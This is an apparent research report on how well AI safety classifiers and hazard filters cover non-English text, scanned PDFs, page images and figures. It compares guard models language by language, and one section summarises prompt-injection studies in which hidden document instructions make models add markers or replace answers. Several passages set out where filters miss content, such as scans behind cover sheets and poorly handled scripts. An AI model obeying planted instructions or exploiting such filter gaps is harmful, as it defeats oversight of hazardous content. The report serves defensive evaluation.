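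OpenAI tested the agent's ability on expert tasks in several languages and on virology questions with images. It also tested the model's responses to disallowed requests that combined text and images, and found 97.9–99.5% of the responses safe. The requests were grouped by subjects such as hate and self-harm, and no category was specifically for biology. All of these tests measured the model rather than the monitor, so outsiders would still need the monitor's results in the same languages and formats to judge the size of the coverage gap.

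## PolyGuard and later guards: hazard classifiers tested language by language

OpenAI doesn't publish its monitor's recall for each language, but researchers can download open guard models and measure their recall. Since 2025, several teams have done this across dozens of languages. Most of their tests use short chat prompts about everyday harms, such as hate speech, fraud and self-harm, so the results are better evidence of how classifiers behave outside English than of how a filter would handle a foreign-language paper.

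### Why accuracy falls outside English

A guard model usually starts as a general language model trained on text in many languages. Developers then train it further on examples labelled safe or unsafe, most of them in English. The model may therefore handle Swahili well enough to translate a cake recipe, even if none of its labelled examples was a cake recipe in Swahili.

Whether the English examples help depends on how the model represents the two languages. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, like a position on a map, and training draws a boundary on that map between cake recipes and everything else. If a Swahili recipe lands close to its English equivalent, the English boundary will probably classify it correctly. If Swahili texts land in an area with no labelled examples, training has never adjusted the boundary there, and the classifier might pass or flag nearly all of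 them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, says that in preliminary tests its guard missed a much larger share of harmful prompts in translation than in English. An early fix added translations of harmful prompts to the training data, but not of harmless ones. The guard then learned to associate non-Latin scripts with danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

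The way language models split words adds to the problem. They read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which favours the languages most common in their training data. The English word "sugar" might be a single token, while the Swahili *sukari* might be split into three fragments that mean little on their own. Bansal and Mishra (2025) suggest in *CREST* that this explains why their classifier did worse in one language with complex word forms than in others that use the same alphabet.

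Developers often make up for missing examples by translating English ones, which introduces errors. Language models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose, and a classifier can mistake that style for a sign of harm or safety. Some models also refuse to translate harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a Swahili refusal entered the data labelled as harmless because the software that looked for refusals recognised only English ones.

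Even a perfect translation leaves out whatever the English text left out. If a collection of English cake recipes doesn't include *kuih lapis*, a steamed layer cake, its Malay translation won't either, so a classifier trained on that translation might not recognise the name.

### PolyGuard

PolyGuard, released in April 2025, was meant to supply the missing examples on a large scale in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swedish. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) started with WildGuardMix, an English collection of user prompts and model responses. They used two open translation models to translate its training portion into the other 16 languages, producing about 1.47 million examples. They then added roughly 430,000 real conversations from public chat logs, many of them not in English.

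Language models supplied most of the labels. For the translated examples, several models labelled the English originals, and the team copied each label to every translation of that example. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because the other labelling model, Llama Guard 3, performed poorly in languages other than English.

Copying labels works only if a translation is as harmful as its original. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had three bilingual annotators judge each of 50 examples per language. The annotators rated the quality of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdicts on the translation and the original nearly always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, the same people judged both versions, which probably made the verdicts more alike.

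The annotators agreed with one another much less about what was harmful, with a score of only 0.46. In these languages, disagreement about what counts as harmful may therefore cause more bad labels than translation does.

The team trained three guard models on this data and tested them on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 prompts and responses. To make the set, GPT-4o translated the test portion of WildGuardMix, then criticised and revised its translations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged across all 17 languages.

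| Guard model | Harmful requests | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 83.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| DuoGuard | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 63.6 |

This comparison favours PolyGuard because its training and test data come from the same English collection. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 74.9 on four sets of outside benchmarks, compared with 70.5 for the best older open guard.

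PolyGuard also performed worse in other languages than in English on the outside benchmarks. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts with translations, its F1 fell from 93.9 in English to 86.4 in the other languages. On XSafety, a larger set of everyday safety prompts, it fell from 72.1 to 35.3. Kumar and colleagues note that XSafety's prompts are shorter than most of PolyGuard's training examples, but the English prompts are shorter too. GPT-4o labeled which prompts were harmful in both benchmarks, so inconsistent labels could account for part of the drop.

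Another experiment suggests that a guard's accuracy depends on the kind of text it was trained on. A version trained only on translations scored 85.0 on PolyGuardPrompts, while one trained only on real conversations scored 64.7. The second version did better on a separate collection of toxic and unsafe text that more closely resembles the real conversations, with recall of 82.3% against 79.8% for the first. A scientific paper resembles neither kind of training data, so a guard like this could do considerably worse on retrieved papers than on chat prompts, even in a language it covers.

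PolyGuard also leaves out low-resource languages. The method needs good models to translate the examples, and the team found none for those languages.

### Faults in the test sets

In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (July 2025), Sowmya Vajjala of Canada's National Research Council compared five safety classifiers on four test sets covering 18 languages. All five had apparently learned from English labels alone, and the accuracy of each varied widely by language. The two most consistent were versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, possibly because their underlying general model was better at other languages.

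Three of the four test sets contained only prompts that their creators considered harmful, so they could measure recall but not false alarms. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. The fourth set also included safe prompts, and Vajjala used it to test the two Granite Guardian models. Both flagged too many of the safe prompts. The gap between their accuracy on harmful and safe prompts was much larger in the lower-resource languages, so good recall in such a language may partly reflect indiscriminate flagging.

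Some of the labels were also wrong, or at least doubtful. The prompts labelled harmful included "Who are the people getting married?" and "How do you feel about old people?" Such labels lower the scores of classifiers that sensibly pass these questions and raise the scores of those that flag too much.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports a similar finding from its developers' review of 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors on English benchmarks. They concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful. The true share may be lower because the developers were judging their own product by their own policy, but Vajjala, who had no such stake, raised the same concern.

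A translated test set contains the same mislabelled prompts in every language. They should lower a consistent classifier's score by about the same amount in each, so they don't explain the differences between languages.

The best average results came from the Granite Guardian models on the one test set that people had written separately in each language. Natural wording may be easier to classify than translated wording, or those prompts may have been more blatant, and the comparison can't show which.

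### Cultural rewriting: Nemotron Safety Guard v3

Three later projects tried different ways of extending a guard to more languages. At NVIDIA, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, concentrated on local references that translation leaves out. They put an English safety dataset through four stages:

1. A language model separated generic examples from those tied to a particular culture, which made up about a quarter.
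2. Another model rewrote the cultural examples for each target region, still in English. A question about an American bake sale, for instance, might become one about sweets for Diwali.
3. Google Translate converted all the examples into eight languages.
4. Software translated each example back into English and discarded it if its safety label had changed. A language model also scored the quality of the translations, and the team removed the worst.

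The back-translation check can catch small but important changes in meaning. For example, "How do I ice a cake?" might come back as "How do I chill a cake?", which a filter for cake decorating should label differently. But the check can also discard a good example if the translation back into English is bad.

The team added invented jailbreaks and trained Nemotron Safety Guard v3 on the resulting 386,661 examples. Its F1 averaged 84.2 across nine languages and several test sets, compared with 83.1 for PolyGuard and 64.2 for NVIDIA's earlier English-trained guard. A version trained on plain translations, without the cultural rewriting, reached 81.7, so most of the improvement over the earlier guard came from having any labelled examples in those languages. Cultural rewriting could help more in practice, since many of the tests were translations and contained few local references.

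Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on 17 languages, some of which were not in its training data. On prompts from their own test set, F1 rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. This suggests that a guard can work in many languages after training on a few. But all the test languages were fairly well resourced, so the experiment doesn't show that the same holds for languages with little digital text.

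### Borrowing from related languages: CREST

CREST applies the same idea to low-resource languages. To decide which languages to train on, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a small multilingual model that turned each prompt into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each language and used a standard clustering method to sort the 100 averages into eight groups. Languages with similar grammar, vocabulary or script tended to fall in the same group.

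They picked one or two languages from each group, 13 in total, and translated a labelled English dataset into them. They then trained XLM-R to classify the translated examples as safe or unsafe. They hoped that training on one language would also shift the boundary between safe and unsafe for the other languages in its group.

| Languages tested | Average F1, larger CREST model |
|---|---|
| English | 86.3 |
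| Five widely used European languages, three of them not in training | 85.7 |
| Eleven low-resource languages, none in training | 84.8 |

The classifier's scores in English and in languages it had never trained on differed by less than two points, which is encouraging. However, these scores cover only 11 low-resource languages, not all 100 that Bansal and Mishra say CREST supports. The tests were also machine-translated, and Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that poor translation limits what they can conclude, especially in low-resource languages. On a cultural safety test that people had collected naturally, the larger CREST model scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. That test covered different subjects, so language may not be the main reason for the lower scores.

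Another experiment compared training languages within the Indic group. A classifier trained on a high-resource language averaged 85.6 across 15 languages in the group, and one trained on a low-resource language averaged 78.0. For two low-resource languages, training on translated examples in the language itself worked about as well as training on the high-resource one. Developers who can't get good examples in a language may therefore lose little by training on a related high-resource language, if one exists.

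### Balanced pairs: HaloGuard

To keep its guard from treating non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm, the HaloGuard team translated harmful and harmless examples together. A language model followed a written policy with 2,940 subcategories to generate pairs of English prompts. The prompts in each pair shared a topic and vocabulary, but only one was harmful. For a cake filter, the pair might be a request for a sponge recipe and a question about the history of sponge cake. The team translated both prompts into 46 languages so that neither the language nor the script would reveal the label.

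Automatic checks removed refusals, repetitive output and translations that made a harmful request milder. The check for milder translations was unreliable in several low-resource African languages. In one pilot it rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks, including a manual review, had confirmed were accurate. The team turned it off for those languages, which therefore had weaker quality control as well as less data.

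*HaloGuard 1.0* gives error rates by language group for two sizes of the guard. The table converts its miss rates into recall.

| Language group | Recall, small model | False positive rate, small model | Recall, large model | False positive rate, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 99.0% | 16.2% | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 98.6% | 22.5% | 98.1% | 17.6% |
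| Arabic-script | 98.0% | 22.9% | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 94.2% | 68.5% | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 91.3% | 62.7% | 88.0% | 52.6% |

Most groups did about as well as English, which had a false positive rate of 22.1% on what appears to be the same test. The report describes the groups' false positive rates as several times the English rate, but it compares them with 4.3%, which comes from a different set of English tests.

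The Indic and Southeast Asian groups are the exceptions. The small model flagged around two-thirds of their harmless prompts and still missed more harmful ones than in English. Raising the threshold for these groups until their false positive rate matched the English rate would lower their recall further.

Each of these two rows probably represents a single language. The averages in the report match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one from each of these groups, so results for other languages in the same groups could be better or worse. There are no results for the seven low-resource African languages, although they supplied 8.4% of the training data.

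In retrieval, these false alarms would mainly harm people who read and publish in the affected languages. A filter that blocked most harmless prompts in a language might also block many ordinary research papers in that language.

### Tests built from local material

Translated tests mostly measure whether a guard recognises English-speaking countries' problems in other languages. Three projects started from local problems instead.

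*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages and draws on questions by 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a chatbot to follow in that setting. Other language models then wrote two conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke at least one of them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages, and software discarded pairs with low translation scores. Most of the wording is therefore synthetic, although it is based on local experts' questions.

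The team tested 15 models in three conditions. Here are the F1 scores for six of them:

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
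| DeepSeek 3.1, 671 billion parameters | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The guards in the top three rows have fixed safety categories and can't adapt to new rules. This puts them at a disadvantage even in English, so the changes across each row are more informative than the overall scores. Nemotron Safety Guard v3 lost almost 20 points when everything was in an African language. If half the conversations broke the rules, as the design suggests, a guard that flagged every conversation would score 66.7, almost the same as Nemotron's 67.0.

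PolyGuard's score barely changed, but it was already low. A steady score across languages can mean a guard is equally poor in all of them.

Most models did better with English rules than with translated ones. The translated rules had lower quality scores than the translated conversations in every language, which may partly explain the gap. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped an eleventh language because almost none of its translations were usable.

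RabakBench focuses on Singapore, where people often mix several languages in one sentence. For *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected comments in Singlish, a local variety of English with words from Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. They turned some of the comments into chat requests and used language models to generate harder examples, which human reviewers checked. Three language models labelled each example by majority vote, and their labels agreed fairly well with those of trained local annotators. Language professionals then prepared sample translations to show another model how to preserve the slang and the level of offence in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

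The resulting benchmark has 5,364 examples, 1,341 in each language. Chua and colleagues found significant drops in performance among the 13 guardrails they tested. But about a fifth of the examples came from a search for mistakes by existing guardrails, so failure rates will probably be higher on this benchmark than in ordinary Singaporean conversations.

The third project, Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, combines work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani. It tested how guardrails judge advice to refugees and asylum seekers, using 30 scenarios, each in both English and Farsi. Three language models answered the questions, and three guardrails judged the answers against a written policy. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi.

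Since the two policies meant the same thing, the verdicts should have matched. One guardrail changed its rating by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36–53% of answers, depending on which model had written them. A second, which gave only pass or fail verdicts, changed its verdict on 10–21% of answers. The third changed its rating by at least two points for at most 3.3% of answers, but it was more lenient than the human annotator, so it may have been consistent only because it approved nearly everything.

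The study is small, one of its authors provided the human ratings, and it measured the quality and safety of advice, not hazardous content. But its results agree with UbuntuGuard's that translating a written policy can change the verdict, which matters for any filter that reads one. A developer who screens documents in many languages should probably keep one version of the policy, usually in English, unless tests show that a translation works better.

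### Technical documents and mass-harm content

None of the results above come from long technical documents, and none measure how well a guard recognises CBRN material in different languages. HaloGuard's policy covers CBRN weapons, but its results by language group combine every kind of harm. A guard could reliably recognise insults in Hindi but not the vocabulary of a chemistry paper.

Even in English, the guard model that Nawal and colleagues tested did much worse on web pages than on requests. These studies don't show whether the drop would be larger or smaller in another language.

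Scientific papers may be easier to flag because many journals that publish in other languages also print an English abstract, which could be enough for a topic classifier to escalate the paper. The second stage would still have to assess the rest of the text.

Length is a separate problem because HaloGuard takes at most 1,200 tokens at a time, while a typical research PDF has about 125,000. Its developers suggest splitting long inputs into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe, as the *Deep Ignorance* classifier did with its chunks. With windows that overlap by half, one paper would need about 200 checks. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless paper would be flagged about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Errors within a paper are likely to be related, which would lower that figure, but HaloGuard's false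 positive rate on prompts was well above 1% in every language group.

The *HaloGuard 1.0* report warns that the guard doesn't check retrieved documents, and that a safe prompt can become unsafe once a system combines it with one. To measure the gap between languages on retrieved documents, a developer would need to run a guard on the same hazardous and harmless technical documents in several languages and calculate its recall and false positive rate for each language.

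### Will better multilingual models close the gap?

One reply to these findings is that the problem will go away without special effort, because guard models inherit most of their language ability from the general models they are built on, and those keep improving. Granite Guardian's results fit this explanation, as do those of Joshi and colleagues, who tested general-purpose models as guards. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, scored 84.6 on prompts without special training for the task. That is close to the 85.2 of Nemotron Safety Guard v3, which had the advantage of training on data with the same definitions of harm as the test.

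UbuntuGuard gives the best evidence on whether general ability is enough in low-resource languages, and it suggests that improvement there has been slower. All seven general-purpose models it tested scored at least 94 when everything was in English, but the best scored 80.6 when everything was in an African language. Translation errors may explain part of the gap. Size alone didn't close it, since the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 52.0 when everything was in an African language, well below the 20-billion-parameter version.

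HaloGuard's results show a similar pattern. Its large model, which has five times as many parameters as its small one, raised fewer false alarms in every language group. But it missed more harmful prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where its performance remained far worse than in the others. The team attributes this to limited training data in those languages, which a larger model can't fully make up for.

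Newer general models would probably do better than these, and a developer could also translate documents into English before classifying them, although this adds delay and possible errors. But the same improvements help the model that reads the retrieved documents. If a developer upgrades the browsing model and keeps a small, older guard in front of it, the coverage gap can grow even if each model handles languages better than its predecessor did. Using the browsing model as the guard would avoid that mismatch, but Joshi and colleagues consider a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B too large for the job. Classifiers that check the browsing model's internal activations, like some of those in GPT-6 Astra, might use its language skills with less computation.

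## Scanned PDFs and pages read as images

Even a guard model that handled every language well would need characters to check. The language tests above all used typed text, but many older papers and government reports are online only as scans. A scan stores each page as a picture, so a filter may find no text in a file that a model can read as images.

### Three ways a PDF reaches a model

Software can copy a PDF's text layer almost instantly, without analysing how the page looks. A plain scan has no text layer, but OCR can create one, and many libraries run OCR when they digitise a document and save the result in the file. Software can also turn each page into an image that a vision-language model reads directly, which requires no text layer.

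The three inputs can differ even for the same cake recipe:

| Version of the recipe | Text layer | New OCR | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and exported as a PDF | Exact text | Nearly exact text | The page as printed |
| Plain scan | Nothing | Most of the text, with errors | The page, including handwritten notes |
| Scan with OCR saved 20 years ago | Text with the old software's errors | Probably fewer errors | The page, including handwritten notes |
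| Plain scan behind a typed cover sheet | The cover sheet only | The cover sheet and most of the recipe | Both pages |

Large developers often send the model both the text extracted from a PDF and an image of each page. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes this arrangement for models with vision, and Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same one. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models read PDF pages as images, and since Gemini 3 they also receive any text stored in the file. Google's cloud manual lists OCR for scanned PDFs as "Not used by default", so by default the model has to read a scan from the page image.

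The user may not know whether the model received a PDF's page images or only its text. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, one way of sending PDFs to Claude supplies only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, has the model read the PDF directly if it can and otherwise uses an OCR engine. Both services' manuals cover files that a developer sends directly, and a product's fetch tool may treat the same file differently.

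### What a text filter receives

A filter that checks only the text layer gets an empty string from a plain scan, even if the model can read the page image. A scan with a cover sheet is harder to catch because text extraction returns a few lines of ordinary prose, such as the library's name and a copyright notice, so a rule that escalates empty documents wouldn't apply. Counting characters page by page would reveal the problem, because the file would have one page with 80 words followed by several with none.

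Scans may also be scarce in the data that developers use to train and test filters. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) notes that collections built from the text stored in PDFs largely exclude scanned pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also cut off files at 1 MB until it raised the limit to 5 MB in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*. In one 2023 crawl, the 1 MB limit left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete, compared with about 2% of HTML pages. PDFs full of high-resolution images are especially likely to exceed the limit. A developer who tested a filter on documents from such a collection could measure excellent recall even if none of the documents were scans.

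### Hidden instructions on page images

The most detailed comparison of text and page images comes from research on a different problem, prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions to the model in a document. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns all untrusted text into images before the model reads it. They expected instructions in images to influence the model less, because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly through text.

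The models could read instructions in images but were less likely to follow them when they conflicted with text. When six models received a single instruction as an image, they nearly always followed it. When they received one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, they were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text. On one benchmark, presenting text as images as a defence cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 75% to zero. Against stronger attacks that adapted to the defence, the rate fell from 100% to 17.8%. Three models did almost as well with images as with text on customer-service tasks, but two of them lost 9–10 points on programming tasks, which require exact characters.

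In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined which hidden instructions still work when text is converted to page images. They prepared 191 English sources, including 80 research papers, both as text and as page images. Both versions had the same facts, hidden instruction and user question, and the question was always given as text. The hidden instruction told the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The team also measured how well six models answered questions from each version without the hidden instructions.

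The table's first three columns of numbers give the percentage of hidden instructions that the model carried out, from text and then from images. The last two give the quality of its answers from clean page images as a percentage of the quality of its answers from text.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer | Ordinary questions | Questions combining two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
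| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74 → 5 | 72 → 11 | 99 → 78 | 99 | 62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78 → 0 | 72 → 0 | 30 → 1 | 99 | 89 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 102 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 → 47 | 98 → 60 | 31 → 0 | 100 | 101 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65 → 4 | 62 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 99 | 101 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65 → 1 | 89 → 7 | 4 → 0 | 93 | 97 |

The models answered ordinary questions almost as well from images as from text, but the protection against hidden instructions was less reliable. Qwen still replaced its answer in 78% of cases when told to, and Gemini still carried out about half of the other hidden instructions. In a follow-up test on three of the models, letting an attacker try eight versions of an instruction removed most of the difference between text and images for Qwen and Gemini, except when the instruction told Gemini to replace its answer. GPT-5-nano remained much better protected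 with images.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the instructions failed because the models couldn't read them. Gemini could transcribe and correctly identify more than 90% of the instructions to add a marker or change the format, but it carried out only 38% of the marker instructions and 58% of the format instructions. When the user gave permission to follow instructions in the document, it carried out all of them. In another test, Qwen obeyed 71% of instructions when given the original text, 1% when given page images, and 42% when given an OCR transcript of the same pages, despite its recognition errors.

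Hazard filters deal with a different risk from hidden instructions, which do harm only if the model follows them. A hazardous passage can do harm if the model merely interprets it correctly and relays the information. The scores on clean documents are therefore more relevant. They suggest that most facts remain usable when a page becomes an image, so we shouldn't expect turning documents into images to protect against hazardous knowledge.

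This defence could even make a text filter less effective. If a developer placed the filter after the conversion, it would get no characters from any document, including typed ones that it used to check. The developer would need to run the filter before the conversion or use a guard that reads images.

The study can't show how well such a guard would work, because it used harmless questions and tested no hazard classifiers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models refused harmful requests less reliably when the requests included images or were themselves presented as images. The usual explanation is that developers do most safety training on text. A guard trained mostly on text could have the same weakness.

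In another experiment, Liu and colleagues stopped Qwen from using the part of its input that contained the hidden instruction. With text, this eliminated the unwanted behaviour. With images, the rate at which Qwen added a marker fell only from 53% to 47%, and the team had to block the whole page to bring it to zero. Qwen's vision encoder, which converts the picture into numbers, had already spread information about the instruction across the page. If facts spread in the same way, a filter would have to erase a dangerous paragraph from the picture before the model processed it, or withhold the entire page.

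### Page images that models don't fully use

In *Found But Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model does not always read everything on every page image, although the results on clean documents might suggest that it does. They wrote 2,346 questions about 1,173 typed documents and gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, 16 page images for each question. For all but two questions, those pages included everything needed for the answer. The team then repeated the questions with the same images plus some of the text from those pages.

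With images alone, the model correctly answered 35.0% of questions that relied on a single passage. OCR text raised this to 50.6%, and text from the PDF's own text layer raised it to 69.1%. When the answer required two passages on different pages, OCR text raised accuracy from 15.3% to 28.7%.

The model's main problem was finding the relevant passages among 16 dense pages, not reading small print. When the team cut those passages out of the page images and supplied them as separate pictures, without any extra text, the model gained about 90% as much as it did from OCR text. Drawing red boxes around the same passages on the full pages didn't help.

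Coverage gaps for scans may therefore be smaller than a model's general reading ability implies, at least when the model receives many pages at once. However, the six models in the study had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed as models in the same family got larger. In tests by Liu and colleagues, several newer models answered as well from page images as from text, even when they had to combine two passages. So a small model's failure to find a fact is poor evidence that a larger browsing model would miss it.

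A guard could have the same weakness. A small vision model that gets 16 pages at once might miss a hazardous paragraph that it would recognise in isolation. Checking one page at a time should help, although more checks mean more chances of a false alarm.

On average, the best matching block of OCR text contained only 76% of the words in the passage that answered the question. That might be enough for a topic classifier, but a more thorough monitor could need the missing words. The images were clean and showed typed documents, which are much easier for OCR than old scans. Extracted text also lowered accuracy somewhat on questions about charts and figures.

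### OCR on older documents

OCR is now very good on clean pages, but old documents are harder. *Carry the Fine Print* (Huang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that one current model scored 96.1 out of 100 on OmniDocBench, a benchmark of whole pages that combines scores for text, formulas and tables.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested OCR on 175 microfilmed pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Investigators and historians use this archive to reconstruct state violence and identify victims. The team measured character error rate (CER), the number of characters one must add, delete or change to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the true text.

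| System | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| Tesseract, a traditional OCR program | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median error rate, so it transcribed a typical page almost perfectly. Its much higher mean indicates that it failed badly on some pages. For instance, if nine pages in ten had an error rate of 1.72%, the tenth would need a rate of about 96% to produce that mean.

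Some systems skipped large parts of a page, while others got stuck repeating the same characters. Vision-language models also corrected spelling mistakes in the original, added text that wasn't there, or substituted plausible words that changed the meaning. This last kind of error may be the worst for a filter, because the transcript reads fluently even when something is missing. Invented words could also cause a false alarm. The team tested only models it could run on its own computers, so the best commercial systems might do better.

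Text in tables can also be hard to extract. *Multimodal CoLRAG-TF* (Yasuno, 2026) describes a search system for 43 Japanese government PDFs on disasters between 1958 and 2025. In a sample of 52 pages containing 38 tables, software could extract stored text from 26 tables (68.4%). Running the OCR program Tesseract on the rest raised the total to 33 (86.8%), and both methods failed on the other five (13.2%). Because the sample is so small, the true failure rate for similar documents could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%.

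Yasuno warns that some degraded scans from the 1950s to the 1980s remain outside the search index, which creates blind spots for historical data. In that system, the missing scans may not create a gap in a filter's coverage, because a model that relies on the index can't retrieve their tables either. But if a developer used the same OCR for a filter and gave the model the original page images, the model might be able to read tables that the filter never checked.

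### Pages in other scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 OCR systems on short texts in 158 scripts. A transcript counted as nearly perfect if its character error rate was at most 5%.

| Scripts | Nearly perfect transcripts, best system | Average of all 14 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| Nine others common online, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Han | 82.7% | 60.0% |
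| The remaining 148 | 7.7% | 2.3% |

Many of the 148 scripts are historical, but some are in everyday use by tens of millions of people. The team created the images from digital text, so these figures don't come from real scans. Accuracy fell further when they made the images look like aged paper. The samples for the 148 scripts were small and sometimes contained only single words.

The systems usually gave no sign that they couldn't read a page. Averaged across scripts, 68.4% of outputs were in a different script from the original, and only 6.0% were blank. A filter that escalates blank transcripts would therefore miss most of these failures. Running two OCR programs and escalating pages where their transcripts differ greatly could catch more, though both programs could make the same mistake.

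Many of the systems were vision-language models, so a browsing model may fail on the same scripts. These failures leave a gap in the filtering only where the browsing model reads a script much better than the filter's OCR does.

### Screening scans without shutting out archive readers

The most direct remedy is to give the filter the same input as the model. If the model receives the text layer and the page images, the filter should check both.

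Giving the guard the same input as the model includes giving it the same level of detail. OpenAI's interface lets developers choose low or high detail for page images, and Google's *Media resolution* lists settings that range from 280 to 1,120 image tokens per PDF page for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. A developer might save money by giving the guard the low setting and the model the high one. But when Huang and colleagues reduced the resolution to halve the number of image tokens, their model's overall score fell from 96.1 to 94.8, with larger losses on formulas than on ordinary text. Small marks such as decimal points and superscripts can disappear, and they can matter a great deal in a technical document.

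Examining pages as images would take archive readers more time and money. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as extracted text and 7,000 as text plus images. In Yasuno's preliminary tests on one workstation, a vision model took 10 seconds to examine each page, and the existing pipeline took 0.5 seconds. At those speeds, a 300-page volume would take 50 minutes instead of two and a half. Privacy can also be an obstacle. Gardella and colleagues kept their tests on local machines because the archive was sensitive, and a guard hosted by another company could break that restriction.

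A developer could instead give the model only the OCR transcript that the filter has checked, so that both work from the same text. This costs less, but the transcript can contain errors and omissions. On a page of 2,000 characters, getting all six letters of a surname wrong adds only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate, yet it could hide the one name that a family is looking for. The reader would also lose any drawings and any handwriting that the OCR missed, and translating the transcript could compound its errors.

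The system can also run OCR on each page and check whether the result roughly matches the stored text layer. If the text layer has 12 words and OCR finds 400, the page should go to a guard that can read images. This would catch plain scans, cover sheets and text layers that belong to a different document.

Old scans would set off many false alarms if the comparison were strict. On the Uruguayan pages, Tesseract got a median of 29.6% of words wrong, and Qwen 3.6 with reasoning got 5.0% wrong. A text layer that nobody has tampered with, but that came from older software, could therefore differ from a new transcript in a quarter of its words. Comparing word counts, or the filter's results for each version, would tolerate more of these errors than requiring exact matches. Even so, delays would mostly affect people who use the oldest and worst-preserved documents.

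The strictest option is to withhold every page that the filter can't read. This stops any hazardous text on those pages from getting through, but nearly all the withheld pages are likely to be harmless. In an archive of 100,000 pages, suppose the filter can't read 10,000 and two of the 100,000 are hazardous. If hazardous pages are as likely to be unreadable as any others, withholding all 10,000 would remove an average of 0.2 hazardous pages. Most of the withheld pages would be damaged records or pages in scripts that OCR handles poorly, for which readers often have few other sources.

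A narrower rule would withhold an unreadable page only if the request, the title or the surrounding pages pointed to a hazardous subject. Someone reading old council minutes could still get help with a faded page, while a similar page in a weapons report would go to a human reviewer. The rule would miss some hazards because the surrounding text may also be unreadable or may not reveal the subject. Under any rule, the answer should list the withheld pages, because readers could otherwise mistake a summary that skips six pages of a 40-page report for a complete one.

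## Llama Guard's vision models: figures, diagrams and protocol images

OCR can recover most of the words on a clean scanned page, but it helps less with a figure, where much of the information is in how the words are arranged and connected. To check a figure properly, a filter has to interpret the picture. Meta's Llama Guard family includes two open guard models that accept images.

### What a figure adds to its caption

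A paper on coffee might include a diagram captioned "Figure 2. Brewing method for all samples". The drawing shows a kettle, a paper filter and a jug. Two arrows from the kettle to the filter are labelled "1: 50 g, 93 °C" and "2: 200 g, after 30 s". Someone could brew the coffee from the drawing, but not from the caption.

| Information | How the drawing shows it | What OCR returns |
|---|---|---|
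| Order of steps | Numbered arrows | The digits, possibly out of order |
| Quantities | Labels beside the arrows | "50 g" and "200 g", with no sign that they refer to water |
| Layout | The filter sits in the neck of the jug | Nothing |
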